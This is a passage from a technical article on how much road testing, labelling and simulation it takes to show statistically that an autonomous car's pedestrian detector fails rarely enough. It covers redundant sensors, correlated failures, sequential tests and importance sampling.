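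The example claim avoids part of this problem by counting a more frequent event. If one run in a hundred ends in a collision, as assumed earlier, a limit of one run per million hours corresponds to 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour. To show that collision rate directly, the engineers would need 300 million collision-free hours, a hundred times as many as they need when counting runs. Using the smaller number of hours depends on the one-in-a-hundred estimate being accurate.

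### Frames and the cost of labels

A crash usually leaves a damaged car and a report, but to find perception errors somebody has to compare the network's output with the right answers. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how many labelled camera frames it would take to show that perception causes acceptably few deaths in German traffic. They began with the distance between fatal accidents and applied one factor after another:

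| Step | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per fatal accident | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km |
| Distance between labelled frames | 10 m | 1 m |
| Factor for statistical evidence | 3.0 (95% confidence) | 9.2 (99.99% confidence) |
| Required improvement on human drivers | 10 times | 100 times |
| Share of the risk allotted to perception | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| **Labelled frames** | **1.5 × 10¹²** | **2.3 × 10¹⁶** |
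| Labelling time per frame | 5 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Hourly wage | €9.19 | €15 |
| **Labelling cost** | **€1.16 trillion** | **€518,000 trillion** |

(The paper's text gives the highest cost as 51,800 trillion euros, a tenth of the figure in its table.) Even the lowest cost is a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. At one megabyte per frame, the highest number of frames would take up 23,000 exabytes, compared with 33,000 for the entire internet that year.

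The two frame counts differ by a factor of about 15,000, and the confidence level accounts for only a factor of three. Most of the rest comes from choices about acceptable risk and guesses about how far a car must travel before a new frame gives independent information. Gottschalk and colleagues kept frames that look harmless, because leaving them out would require assuming that someone can reliably separate harmless scenes from dangerous ones.

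Their frames are spaced too far apart for the example car, because counting runs requires a label for every frame in which a pedestrian is in the car's path. The 3.0 million hours contain 216 billion frames, which would cost about €165 billion to label at the lowest price. If the car has ten such encounters per hour, each lasting three seconds, only 1.8 billion frames need labels, and the cost falls to about €1.4 billion. But the engineers need to find those encounters without relying on the detector under test.

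All of these prices are based on people drawing the labels, as Gottschalk and colleagues did in 2021. An automatic labeller replaces most of the wages with computing time. It can be a larger network that runs after the drive and uses other sensors and both earlier and later frames. At an illustrative price of a hundredth of a cent per frame, the lowest estimate of €1.16 trillion would fall to €150 million, while the highest would still be €2.3 trillion. People could then check only the stretches where the labeller and the detector disagree. If there were one such stretch per hour and each took five minutes to check, the checks for 3.0 million hours of driving would take 250,000 hours and cost €2.3 million at the lowest wage.

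Cheaper labels don't shorten the driving, though, and they make it harder to know whether every event was found. A labeller trained on images similar to the detector's may miss the same people, and comparing the two would not reveal those misses. To show with 95 percent confidence that the labeller finds at least 90 percent of runs, the engineers would have to test it on 29 runs found by other means, and it would have to find all of them. A good detector produces fewer than one run per million hours, so most of the 29 would have to come from older detectors or be shorter than ten frames. The labeller may find those more easily than the runs that matter.

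### What driverless fleets have demonstrated

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, the largest fleet they could cite, Google's, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, the robotaxi company Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is more than the 161 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's table gives for showing a 20 percent improvement in injuries. Waymo reports an 82 percent reduction, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The human figure includes an adjustment for injury crashes not reported to the police.

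Crashes with serious or fatal injuries are rarer, but the combined data are now sufficient for them as well. Waymo's published rates imply three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Applying the Poisson test to the cities separately shows how much the answer depends on mileage:

| Area | Million miles | Serious or fatal crashes | 95% upper bound per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
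|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| All areas | 271.3 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but this is weak evidence. Human drivers would have had about two over the same distance, and with an average of two there is a fair chance of having none. In Austin the bound is only just below the human rate. For all areas together it is about a seventh of the human rate. Waymo leaves a crash out of the serious category if it has not obtained the police report in time, but adding three serious crashes would raise the bound only to about a fifth of the human rate.

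These are a company's figures about its own cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compares Waymo's cars with human drivers using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In Austin, where Waymo's cars drove few miles, their crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers.

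The researchers had to decide which incidents to count, because driverless fleets report scrapes that a human driver would ignore. They judged only 22 percent of 736 crashes on public roads, involving several companies, serious enough for a typical driver to report. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, since the other companies do not publish how far their cars drive without a person. Without that mileage, outsiders cannot apply the Poisson test to those fleets, however many crashes they report.

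Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for deaths, because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference from human drivers. Its mileage is very close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths, and it compares the fleet with the average for all US roads. One death would raise the required distance to 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million. In March 2026 Waymo was adding over 4 million miles a week, so it could reach these distances within about a year and a half. If its true death rate were half the human average, it would need about 1.8 billion miles for a good chance of showing any improvement, which would take another seven years at that pace. Demonstrating a 20 percent improvement would take more than fifty years.

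At the 25 miles per hour that Kalra and Paddock assumed, the fleet's 271.3 million miles would have taken about 11 million hours, more than three times what the event-free test requires. A large operator could collect enough hours to support a claim of one run of missed detections per million hours. Only the operator could count these runs, because public crash data don't include them. The miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo combines them to measure the effect of its service as a whole, and relies on a separate safety case to approve each new release.

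Supporting the claim by counting collisions with pedestrians would take far more driving than Waymo has done. Waymo lists seven such crashes that caused an injury, where human drivers would have had 93. That is a large and statistically clear reduction, but the rate is still about 0.6 per million hours, some 60 times the collision rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour assumed for the example car. The seven include crashes that were not the car's fault and that no detector could have prevented, so they do not show that perception falls short. To demonstrate 10⁻⁸ per hour from collisions alone, the fleet would have to drive 7.5 billion miles without one.

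### After an event is found and fixed

Suppose the example fleet has driven 2 million hours when the detector fails for ten frames to detect a man carrying a large sheet of plywood. The engineers add similar images to the training data, and the retrained detector detects him. They would like to exclude the failure from the count and drive the remaining million hours.

Betschinske and colleagues do not allow this. A test with a limit of zero events fails when one occurs, and if the event is serious enough to require a change to the system, a new test has to begin. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the reason: tests support a reliability claim only for the software version that the engineers tested.

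Suppose a hypothetical detector has 1,000 separate weaknesses, such as plywood, umbrellas or a certain kind of raincoat, each causing one run per 100 million hours. Together they cause ten runs per million hours, ten times the limit. In 3.0 million hours the engineers will find about 30 runs, and suppose they fix the cause of each one perfectly. If they cross out the fixed events but keep the hours, their record will contain 3.0 million hours and no unexplained runs. But about 970 weaknesses will remain, and the detector will still exceed the limit nearly tenfold.

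Restarting the count avoids this error but can require much more driving. A detector whose event rate is a third of the limit will need an average of 5.1 million hours to complete an event-free stretch of 3.0 million, if fixes leave its overall rate unchanged. Restarts also give a poor detector more chances to pass. A detector exactly at the limit will eventually complete the same stretch by luck, after 19 million hours on average. Engineers who expect to need a second attempt could divide the permitted 5 percent between the two, which raises the requirement for each to 3.7 million event-free hours.

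Unlike people who count crashes, perception engineers can run the new detector on the recorded images and see what it would have reported, without driving the 2 million hours again. At one megabyte per frame, those recordings would take up 144 petabytes. The replay shows whether the retrained network has started to miss people whom the old one detected, but it is weaker evidence than new driving because the engineers used the same recordings to find and repair the fault. To keep the test fair, they could set aside recordings that the developers never see, but each time they report a failure from that set to the developers, the set becomes a little less independent of the next version.

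If a long series of fixes lowers the event rate, the curve can be extended to estimate when the rate will reach the limit. Zhao, Salako and colleagues consider such extrapolation useful for planning but not for safety decisions. They studied the rate at which human drivers take over from test vehicles, but the same objection applies to runs of misses, since the next update could make the detector worse.

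### Reducing the amount of driving

Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways to reduce the test effort for residual risk, the risk that remains after a manufacturer has applied its safety measures. They started from an example in ISO 21448, an automatic emergency brake that might brake without cause. They rated each approach for how well engineers can quantify the saving, what could invalidate the result, what is still missing before engineers can use it, and how much they must know about the system's internal design. They stress that the ratings are subjective.

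Betschinske and colleagues give one of their best ratings to the approach the example claim already uses, setting a limit on a dangerous event instead of the harm it sometimes causes. Accepting less confidence would also reduce the hours needed. The example in ISO 21448 uses 67 percent, which would reduce the 3.0 million hours to 1.1 million. But a detector exactly at the limit would then pass one time in three, and Betschinske and colleagues regard an unjustified reduction in confidence as a serious threat to the validity of the result.

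Sequential testing deals with the problem of stopping and restarting. In the version that the statistician Abraham Wald developed, the engineers compare two rates throughout the test: the limit, and a better rate that they hope the system achieves. They calculate how much more probable the events so far would be under one rate than under the other, and stop when the ratio is large enough in either direction. Suppose the hoped-for rate is a third of the limit, and the engineers accept a 5 percent chance of passing a detector at the limit and a 20 percent chance of failing one that achieves the better rate. They can then accept the detector after

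4.2 million hours + 1.65 million hours × (number of events so far).

They reject it if, for example, two runs occur within the first 0.96 million hours or three within 2.6 million.

The minimum is longer than the 3.0 million hours of the fixed test, but each run adds 1.65 million hours instead of forcing the engineers to start over. A detector with a third of the allowed failure rate would reach a decision after about 6.3 million hours on average, while the fixed test that gives it the same 80 percent chance of passing takes 9.2 million. Betschinske and colleagues likewise see the main advantage in the freedom to stop or continue, not in a shorter minimum. They warn that an earlier proposal for driver assistance systems set the second rate on the wrong side of the limit, and so lost the guarantee that an unacceptable system rarely passes.

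Driving where failures are more likely could reduce the hours further. If the engineers sent the fleet to crowded streets at dusk, it would encounter more pedestrians per hour. They could then correct the count by weighting each event according to how common its conditions are in normal use, a method statisticians call importance sampling. If the chosen streets contain ten times as many difficult encounters per hour as ordinary driving, the engineers might need only a tenth of the hours, provided that runs occur only in such encounters and that the factor of ten is right. A run caused by something they had not anticipated, such as a reflection on an empty country road, would be less likely to appear in the test than in normal use. Betschinske and colleagues found no published work that applies the method to road testing, and they rate its threats to validity as severe.

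Bayesian methods can shorten the test by including earlier evidence, but the result depends on how the engineers express that evidence as a prior. With a flat prior, which favours no rate in advance, the requirement stays at 3.0 million hours. A common alternative, Jeffreys' prior, gives more weight to rates near zero and lowers the requirement to 1.9 million hours without any new information about the car. Betschinske and colleagues do not accept this reduction as a reason to drive less. They consider redundancy and simulation promising but incomplete, and found no approach that could fully replace driving on real roads.

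## Dividing the test between redundant detectors

With one camera and one detector, the example car needs 3.0 million event-free hours. The engineers could add a lidar and a second network that detects pedestrians in its data, and let the car brake if either detector detects one in the car's path. The car would miss a pedestrian only if both detectors failed at once. If they fail independently, each with probability p in an hour of driving, both fail in the same hour with probability p². To keep p² below one in a million, p only has to be below one in a thousand, the square root of the target.

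A rate of one failure per thousand hours is easy to demonstrate. The engineers divide the permitted 5 percent error equally between the two tests, so the zero-event test requires −ln 0.025 / 10⁻³ ≈ 3,700 hours for each detector. The fleet of 1,000 cars would collect those hours in less than a day.

The second detector also brings its own false alarms, and a car that brakes when either detector reports a pedestrian will brake for all of them. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, by three researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, avoids this with three systems and a majority vote. Each system uses a different technology and judges whether the current situation is dangerous. The car accepts a situation as safe if at least two systems do, so two of them have to be wrong together to cause either a miss or a false alarm. The researchers don't require full independence.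 They assume that for any two systems

P(both err) ≤ c × P(first errs) × P(second errs),

separately for misses and for false alarms. With c = 1 the systems fail together no more often than chance would produce, and a larger c allows some dependence. If each system makes each kind of mistake with probability at most p, the three pairs and two kinds of mistake give a combined probability of at most 6cp². For a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the paper concludes that about 10⁵ examples are enough to test each system, instead of 10⁹ for the whole.

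Mobileye still uses this argument. According to its web page *True Redundancy*, separate camera and radar-lidar channels need only tens of thousands of hours of validation data, while a system that merges the sensor data earlier needs hundreds of millions. The larger figure is roughly the square of the smaller one. On another page, Mobileye describes the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the channels' separate probabilities, which is correct only if the channels fail independently.

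### How correlation reduces the saving

The usual measure of dependence between two kinds of failure is the Pearson correlation ρ (rho). It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the detectors always fail together. To calculate it, one takes the amount by which joint failures exceed the chance level p² and divides by the variance of a single detector's failures, p(1 − p):

ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

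Solving for the joint probability, and using the fact that 1 − p is almost 1 for a good detector, gives the formula that Gottschalk and colleagues use:

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p².

Dividing the probability that both detectors fail by p gives the probability that one fails when the other does, which is about ρ + p. With ρ = 0.01 and a small p, the second detector works in about 99 of 100 cases where the first fails. This is a large benefit, but at this ρ the second detector reduces the failure rate by at most a factor of 100, however good the two detectors are.

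For the example car, with an hour as the trial and a target of 10⁻⁶, the formula gives:

| Correlation ρ | Permitted failures of each detector | Event-free hours for each detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,700 |
| 0.001 | 1 per 1,600 hours | 6,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 per 10,000 hours | 37,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 per 100,000 hours | 370,000 |
| 0.6 | 1 per 600,000 hours | 2.2 million |

At a correlation of 0.6, two separate tests take 4.4 million hours, while running both detectors together and counting joint failures takes 3.0 million. This direct test is also easier to pass, because one detector's failure doesn't count if the other compensates for it.

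The constant c in the Mobileye argument can hide a lot of correlation. It equals about 1 + ρ/p, so if ρ stays fixed, c grows as the detectors improve. If each pair of systems had a correlation of 0.01, each system would have to err less than once in 60 million hours to meet the target of 10⁻⁹, and c would be about 600,000. The estimate of 10⁵ examples holds only if c stays close to 1 even when p is around one in 100,000.

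A third detector helps, but again much less than it would if the detectors were independent. Three independent detectors would need only about 400 hours each. Gottschalk and colleagues work out the case where the correlation is 0.01 both between the first two detectors' failures and between their joint failures and the third's. For the example car, this gives about 4,000 hours per detector. This figure assumes that the third detector still finds nine out of ten pedestrians that the first two both miss.

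### An hour, a kilometre or a frame

Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that two independent systems would reduce their lowest requirement from 1.5 trillion labelled frames to 52 million. They take the square root of the tolerable probability per kilometre, then convert the resulting distance into frames at one every ten metres. If they had defined the probability per frame from the start, the same method would have given about 5 million frames for the same cars, roads and target.

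The difference comes from the square root. Dividing each trial into 100 smaller ones divides the tolerable probability per trial by 100 but its square root only by 10. Each detector may then fail ten times as often per kilometre, and the test needs a tenth of the data. The example car shows how far this can go:

| Trial | Trials per hour | Permitted failures of each detector | Event-free hours for each detector |
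|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 | 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,700 |
| One encounter with a pedestrian | 10 | 1 per 320 hours | 1,200 |
| Half a second | 7,200 | 1 per 12 hours | 43 |

The length of the trial determines which failures count as joint. If a trial lasts an hour, the detectors fail jointly when the camera detector misses one person at 9:05 and the lidar detector misses another at 9:50. That is too strict, because each detector could have caught the person the other missed. If a trial lasts half a second, only failures within the same half second count, which is closer to what matters for the car.

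But shorter trials also need a stronger assumption. The half-second calculation is valid only if the lidar detector is no more likely to fail when the camera detector fails than in an average half second. Most half seconds contain no pedestrian to miss. With ten three-second encounters per hour, someone is in the car's path for 30 seconds of each hour, so all of both detectors' failures fall within 1/120 of the time. Even if the detectors failed independently within each encounter, joint failures would be 120 times as common as the half-second calculation predicts. The encounter is therefore the most natural trial for the example car, because both detectors face the same person and the car is in danger if neither finds them.

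The apparent savings from shorter trials disappear once the failures are correlated. If ρ is 0.01 for the chosen trial, all three rows of the table come to about 37,000 hours, because ρp then outweighs p² and solving for p no longer involves a square root.

### Networks that make the same mistakes

To measure ρ for neural networks, Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on two image collections, one of handwritten letters and one of photographs in ten categories. They varied whether the two networks shared their training images, their architecture and the method of setting their initial weights. Networks that shared training images had error correlations of 0.71 on the letters and about 0.74 on the photographs. With separate training images, the correlations fell to about 0.58 and 0.65. Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference, although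 the two architectures differed by only one layer.

The two networks' errors were most strongly correlated when the networks were most certain. The researchers sorted the images into eight equal groups by how certain the two networks were. In the most certain group, the correlation between their errors was 0.99 or 1.0, so when one network was wrong, the other nearly always was too. In the least certain group, it was between 0.23 and 0.45. A safeguard that flags uncertain outputs would therefore miss the errors that a second network is least able to correct.

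They then tried to train the networks to make independent errors, by adding a penalty that discouraged each network from repeating the other's wrong answers. A moderate penalty lowered the correlation on the letters to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy from 93.5 to almost 94.5 percent. A very strong penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average individual accuracy fell from 91 to 72 percent. Two networks that inaccurate would both be wrong on about 8 percent of the letters even with no correlation, compared with about 6.5 percent for the original pair, so the lower correlation could not make up for the lost accuracy.

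The gap between theory and experiment became very large with five networks. If five networks with an accuracy of about 92 percent failed independently, all five would be wrong on two or three letters in a million. In the experiment, all five were wrong on about 4 percent of letters.

Different views of the same object helped more. In another experiment, five networks each received an image of the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, a rough stand-in for different sensors. The average correlation was about 0.24 without any special training. All five networks were wrong at once on 3 percent of the digits, about 30 times as many as if their errors were independent. Adding the penalty did not help further. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that, with correlations like these, redundancy would reduce the amount of test data needed by at most a factor of ten.

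Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, found a similar pattern with handwritten digits. Two networks of the same type, which differed only in the numerical precision of their internal signals, were wrong on 1.60 and 1.51 percent of the images. They gave the same wrong answer on 1.12 percent, whereas both would be wrong on only 0.02 percent by chance. The correlation was about 0.7. When Doran and Reif paired the first network with one of a quite different type, which was wrong on only 0.42 percent, both gave the same wrong answer on 0.19 percent, and the correlation was about 0.2. The larger difference in design helped, but the weaker network still repeated almost half of the better network's mistakes.

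All of these are small images, and most of the networks are wrong far more often than a pedestrian detector could be allowed to be, so the correlations don't carry over directly to a car. But they show that separate training doesn't guarantee independent failures, which software engineers had found with ordinary programs decades earlier. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises that history. Eckhardt and Lee used a mathematical model to explain why separately developed programs fail together, and Knight and Leveson then measured the effect in 27 programs that different people had written for the same task.

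Eckhardt and Lee's explanation is that some inputs are hard for every detector. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 is so hard to detect that each of two detectors has a 50% chance of missing them, and neither detector ever misses anyone else. Each detector then misses one pedestrian in 20,000. The detectors fail independently on any given pedestrian, yet they both miss the same pedestrian in one case out of 40,000. Multiplying their separate miss rates would have predicted one in 400 million.

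### Camera, lidar and radar

The usual reply is that a car's sensors differ far more than two networks that receive the same image. The Mobileye paper notes that radar works well in bad weather but can make errors around metal objects, while a camera can handle metal objects but has trouble in bad weather. Fog affects both camera and lidar, but the paper argues that their mistakes are likely to differ. The camera would miss objects, while the lidar would report objects that aren't there because its light reflects off particles in the air. The car would probably also slow down in fog, which would make a false alarm less dangerous.

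This reply has theoretical support. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also describes a result by Littlewood and Miller, who showed that deliberately different methods can in principle fail together less often than independent methods would. This happens if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, so that ρ is negative. Whether this is true of camera and lidar has to be measured, and the Mobileye paper reports no such measurement.

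Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, supply some of the missing data. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the nuScenes dataset and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The last two columns of this table follow from their figures by the formula above:

| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both, if independent | Correlation |
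|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% | 0.31 |
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |

The miss rates are high because the count includes distant and barely visible objects and treats a badly placed box as a miss. The correlations are clearly lower than for networks that use the same images, so using different sensors helps, but the correlations are still well above zero, even at close range. Distance is one shared cause of misses, since a distant object covers few pixels and returns few laser points.

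These figures don't show how often two much better detectors would both miss an object. Within ten metres, both detectors miss an object only 1.8 times as often as they would if their misses were independent (c = 1.8). If that ratio stayed the same while each detector improved to one miss in a thousand, both would miss about 1.8 objects in a million. If the correlation of 0.16 stayed the same instead, both would miss about 160 in a million. Which figure is closer depends on whether improvements remove shared misses as quickly as the others. If the remaining misses are mostly people who are nearly hidden, the correlation may even rise, because camera and lidar both need a clear line of sight.

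Cao and colleagues also looked at single moments rather than runs of misses. Their analysis leaves out weather and lighting, and they name radar as a possible extension. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, list physical causes that can affect several sensors at once. Fog and rain weaken and scatter a lidar's signal, so the lidar may also miss objects in weather that blinds the camera. Dust can interfere with both lidar and radar, and temperature changes can shift their calibration. Possenti and colleagues found that earlier studies gave little attention to faults that occur together. They have published software that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded camera, lidar and radar data, including bursts that last for many frames. Engineers could use it to test whether two detectors fail under the same bad conditions, but they would still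 need road data to know how often those conditions occur.

Gottschalk and colleagues note that a single network that combines all the sensors' data can't benefit from divided testing and has to pass the direct test as a whole. But such networks are often more accurate. Cao and colleagues report a mean average precision, a common accuracy score for detectors, of 55.0 percent for their camera detector, 65.5 percent for their lidar detector, and 72.1 percent for the best combined network they tested. A manufacturer may therefore have to choose between a better detector and one that is easier to test.

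Redundancy can be worthwhile even when failures are correlated. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports that in experiments with ordinary software, adding a second, different version reduced the probability of failure by a factor of 10 to 100 on average. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) also cites research that found useful gains without independence. For the example car, a factor of 10 would mean 370,000 hours of testing per detector and a factor of 100 would mean 37,000, both far less than 3.0 million. But these factors are averages over many pairs of programs, and the engineers would need to know the factor for their own two detectors.

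### The cost of proving independence

Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much data it takes to show that a correlation is low enough. To get nearly the full benefit of the square root, ρ must be no larger than p, which is one in a thousand for the example car. A correlation estimated from N trials has a random error of about 1/√N if the true value is zero. With 1.645 as the factor for 95 percent confidence, the engineers therefore need

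1.645/√N ≤ 0.001, so N ≥ 2.7 million hours.

This is almost the same as the 3.0 million hours of the direct test, and it assumes the best result, an observed correlation of exactly zero. In general the requirement is about 2.7 divided by the tolerable probability for the whole system, so it grows as quickly as the direct test's requirement when the target becomes stricter.

Accepting a larger correlation doesn't avoid the problem. If the engineers settle for ρ = 0.01, they have to show that the lidar detector shares fewer than one in a hundred of the camera detector's failures. That takes 300 camera failures, with the lidar detector working in every one. But at this correlation each detector can fail at most once in 10,000 hours, so collecting 300 failures takes at least 3 million hours. The engineers could collect them sooner from an older, worse camera detector, but many of its failures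 would probably be easy cases for the lidar detector. The few failures that remain in the final version could be the ones that both detectors share.

Gleirscher and colleagues tried to establish independence in another way for their freight-train obstacle detector. They acknowledge that fog, snow and sandstorms can affect both cameras of a module, but they expect at least one channel to detect such conditions and stop the train, for example when successive images are identical and show no clear shapes. For the remaining cases, they rely on the chi-squared test of pixels described earlier, which cannot show that the channels' misses are independent.

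A chi-squared test can also fail to find a relationship because it has too little data. If the engineers applied it to the detectors' misses instead of the pixels, they would still need nearly 80,000 obstacle images for an 80 percent chance of finding a correlation of 0.01. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) also describes the independence of redundant machine-learning systems as difficult to demonstrate.

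One advantage of the train design over the example car is that each channel may miss up to 4 percent of obstacles. At that rate, a correlation of 0.04 would only double the number of obstacles that both channels of a module miss, and about 1,700 images could be enough to rule out a higher correlation. But the designers then combine three modules, each of which misses only 0.16 percent of obstacles. To show that the correlation between just two of these modules is equally low, they would need about a million images of obstacles, more than twice as many as the test of a single network required.

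## Estimating rare failures in simulation

Engineers who cannot drive 3.0 million event-free hours, or show that two detectors fail independently, can test the software in simulated traffic instead. A simulator costs much less per hour than a fleet and injures nobody. Engineers also only have to simulate the encounters with pedestrians, not the empty road between them. If the example car has ten three-second encounters per hour, it is allowed to fail in at most one of every ten million encounters.

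### The cost of plain simulation

The simplest method, Monte Carlo simulation, draws encounters at random in the proportions in which they occur on the road and counts the failures. If each of N runs fails with a small probability p, the count will be about Np, with a typical error of √(Np). Dividing one by the other gives

relative error ≈ 1/√(Np).

For a standard error of 10 percent, the engineers need about 100 failures, which takes about 100/p runs. That is 10⁸ runs for a probability of one in a million and 10⁹ for the example car. About a third of such estimates will be off by more than 10 percent, and reducing that share to one in twenty takes nearly four times as many runs. Simulating a billion three-second encounters in real time would occupy 1,000 computers for about five weeks, and the engineers would have to repeat the runs for every retrained detector. An upper bound requires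 fewer runs. If 30 million random encounters produce no failure, the engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that the probability is below one in ten million.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It includes a plain simulation of this kind, with illustrative numbers, in which another vehicle partly blocks the lane. From 100,000 runs, the estimated probability of an injury above a certain severity is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. With 0.02 such encounters per hour, that gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour, about ten times the permitted total, so Werling, Faller and colleagues add a limit on the car's speed relative to the neighbouring lane.

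Counting injuries in 100,000 runs would have given only five or six, with an error of about 42 percent. Werling and colleagues reduce the error to 10 percent by calculating an injury probability from the impact in each run and averaging those probabilities. This works less well for complete failures of perception. If sensors fail independently, the test results in the same paper imply that two of the car's three sensors miss the same object in about 11 of every million encounters. A batch of 100,000 runs then has a one in three chance of containing no such failure, and its error estimate would not reflect the omission.

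### Importance sampling

Importance sampling, which could send a test fleet to crowded streets at dusk, is easier to apply in simulation because the engineers set the probability of everything they simulate. They choose a sampling distribution q in which failures are common. They then multiply each failure by a weight p(x)/q(x), the probability of that encounter on the road divided by its probability in the test:

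estimate = (1/N) × Σ 1{run fails on x} × p(x)/q(x).

Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a person in dark clothes at dusk, and the detector produces a run of misses in 1 percent of these encounters and in no others, so the true failure probability is one in a million. The engineers simulate 20,000 encounters and make half of them dusk encounters. A dusk encounter has a probability of 0.0001 on the road and 0.5 in the test, so each failure has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The 10,000 dusk encounters produce about 100 failures, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 10⁻⁶. Plain simulation would need 100 million runs for the same accuracy.

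Suppose the detector also fails on people who carry large objects, a problem the engineers have not thought of. These people also make up one encounter in 10,000, and the detector fails on 3 percent of them, which raises the true probability of failure to 4 × 10⁻⁶. The half of the test that follows ordinary traffic will contain about one such encounter, with a 3 percent chance of a failure. In 97 tests out of 100, the engineers will therefore find only the dusk failures and report 10⁻⁶, a quarter of the true value, with an apparent error of 10 percent. In the other three tests, a failure with a weight of 2 will raise the estimate to about 10⁻⁴, 25 times too high. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but a single test will almost always give a figure that is too low.

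*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees that hold for a finite number of runs. Such guarantees can be very loose when a few weights are large. In the example with the large objects, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for such guarantees, would give an upper bound of about 1.7 percent on the failure probability, which is valid but several thousand times the true value.

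### Adaptive sampling and a model of perception errors

Engineers often don't know which encounters q should favour, but they can find out in stages with adaptive sampling. At each stage, they run a batch of simulations, rank them by how close they came to a crash, and change q to make the most dangerous ones more probable. The early batches don't need to contain any crashes, because near misses are enough to improve q. The engineers then fix q, run a final batch, and weight each crash in it by p/q.

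*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) applies this to an automated braking task in the CARLA driving simulator. A car starts 15 metres behind another, both at 70 km/h. When the front car brakes abruptly, the following car must detect it within ten metres and brake. Each run has 100 steps of 0.05 seconds, and a gap of less than two metres counts as a crash.

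Instead of running the detector on simulated images, the researchers use a perception-error model, which predicts how a real perception system would err in a given situation. Their model is a small neural network that takes the type, position, rotation and visibility of the car ahead and outputs the probability that the detector finds it. They trained it on the detector's results for 37,498 labelled objects in KITTI, a public collection of road images. They argue that a simulation doesn't need photorealistic images if the simulated perception system makes errors in the same situations as the real one.

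They compared adaptive sampling with plain simulation and with a fixed q that misses the car ahead in half of all frames:

| Method | Runs that ended in a crash | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| Fixed q, 100 runs | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Fixed q, 1,000 runs | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive sampling | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

If the adaptive estimate is right, plain simulation would need about 200 trillion runs to produce one crash on average. Adaptive sampling used about 1,200 runs, including those used to learn q. The learned q barely changes the detector's accuracy while the cars are far apart, but reduces accuracy as they approach the distance at which braking becomes urgent.

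The fixed q produced more crashes but a far lower estimate. Suppose the example car's detector misses 5 percent of frames independently, and the engineers simulate 60-frame encounters with a q that misses 50 percent. A typical simulated encounter then contains 30 misses and has a weight of about 10⁻²². On the road, most encounters with a run of ten misses would contain only a few others. A sequence with exactly ten misses would have a weight of almost 9,000, but q hardly ever produces one. The test therefore produces many failures, but nearly all are of a kind that would practically never happen on the road.

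The problem isn't visible in the reported standard errors. With the fixed q and 100 runs, the standard error was only 18 percent of the estimate, yet 1,000 runs gave an estimate 18,000 times as large. The adaptive estimate has a standard error of 76 percent, and no true value was available to check it against.

### Splitting

Splitting divides a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. For the example car, the engineers could simulate 1,000 encounters and keep the 100 with the longest runs of misses. They copy these up to the moment when the run reached the length needed to stay in the test, and continue the copies with new random numbers until they have 1,000 encounters again. They then repeat the process with a longer required run. If one encounter in ten passes each level, the probability of passing seven levels is

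0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷.

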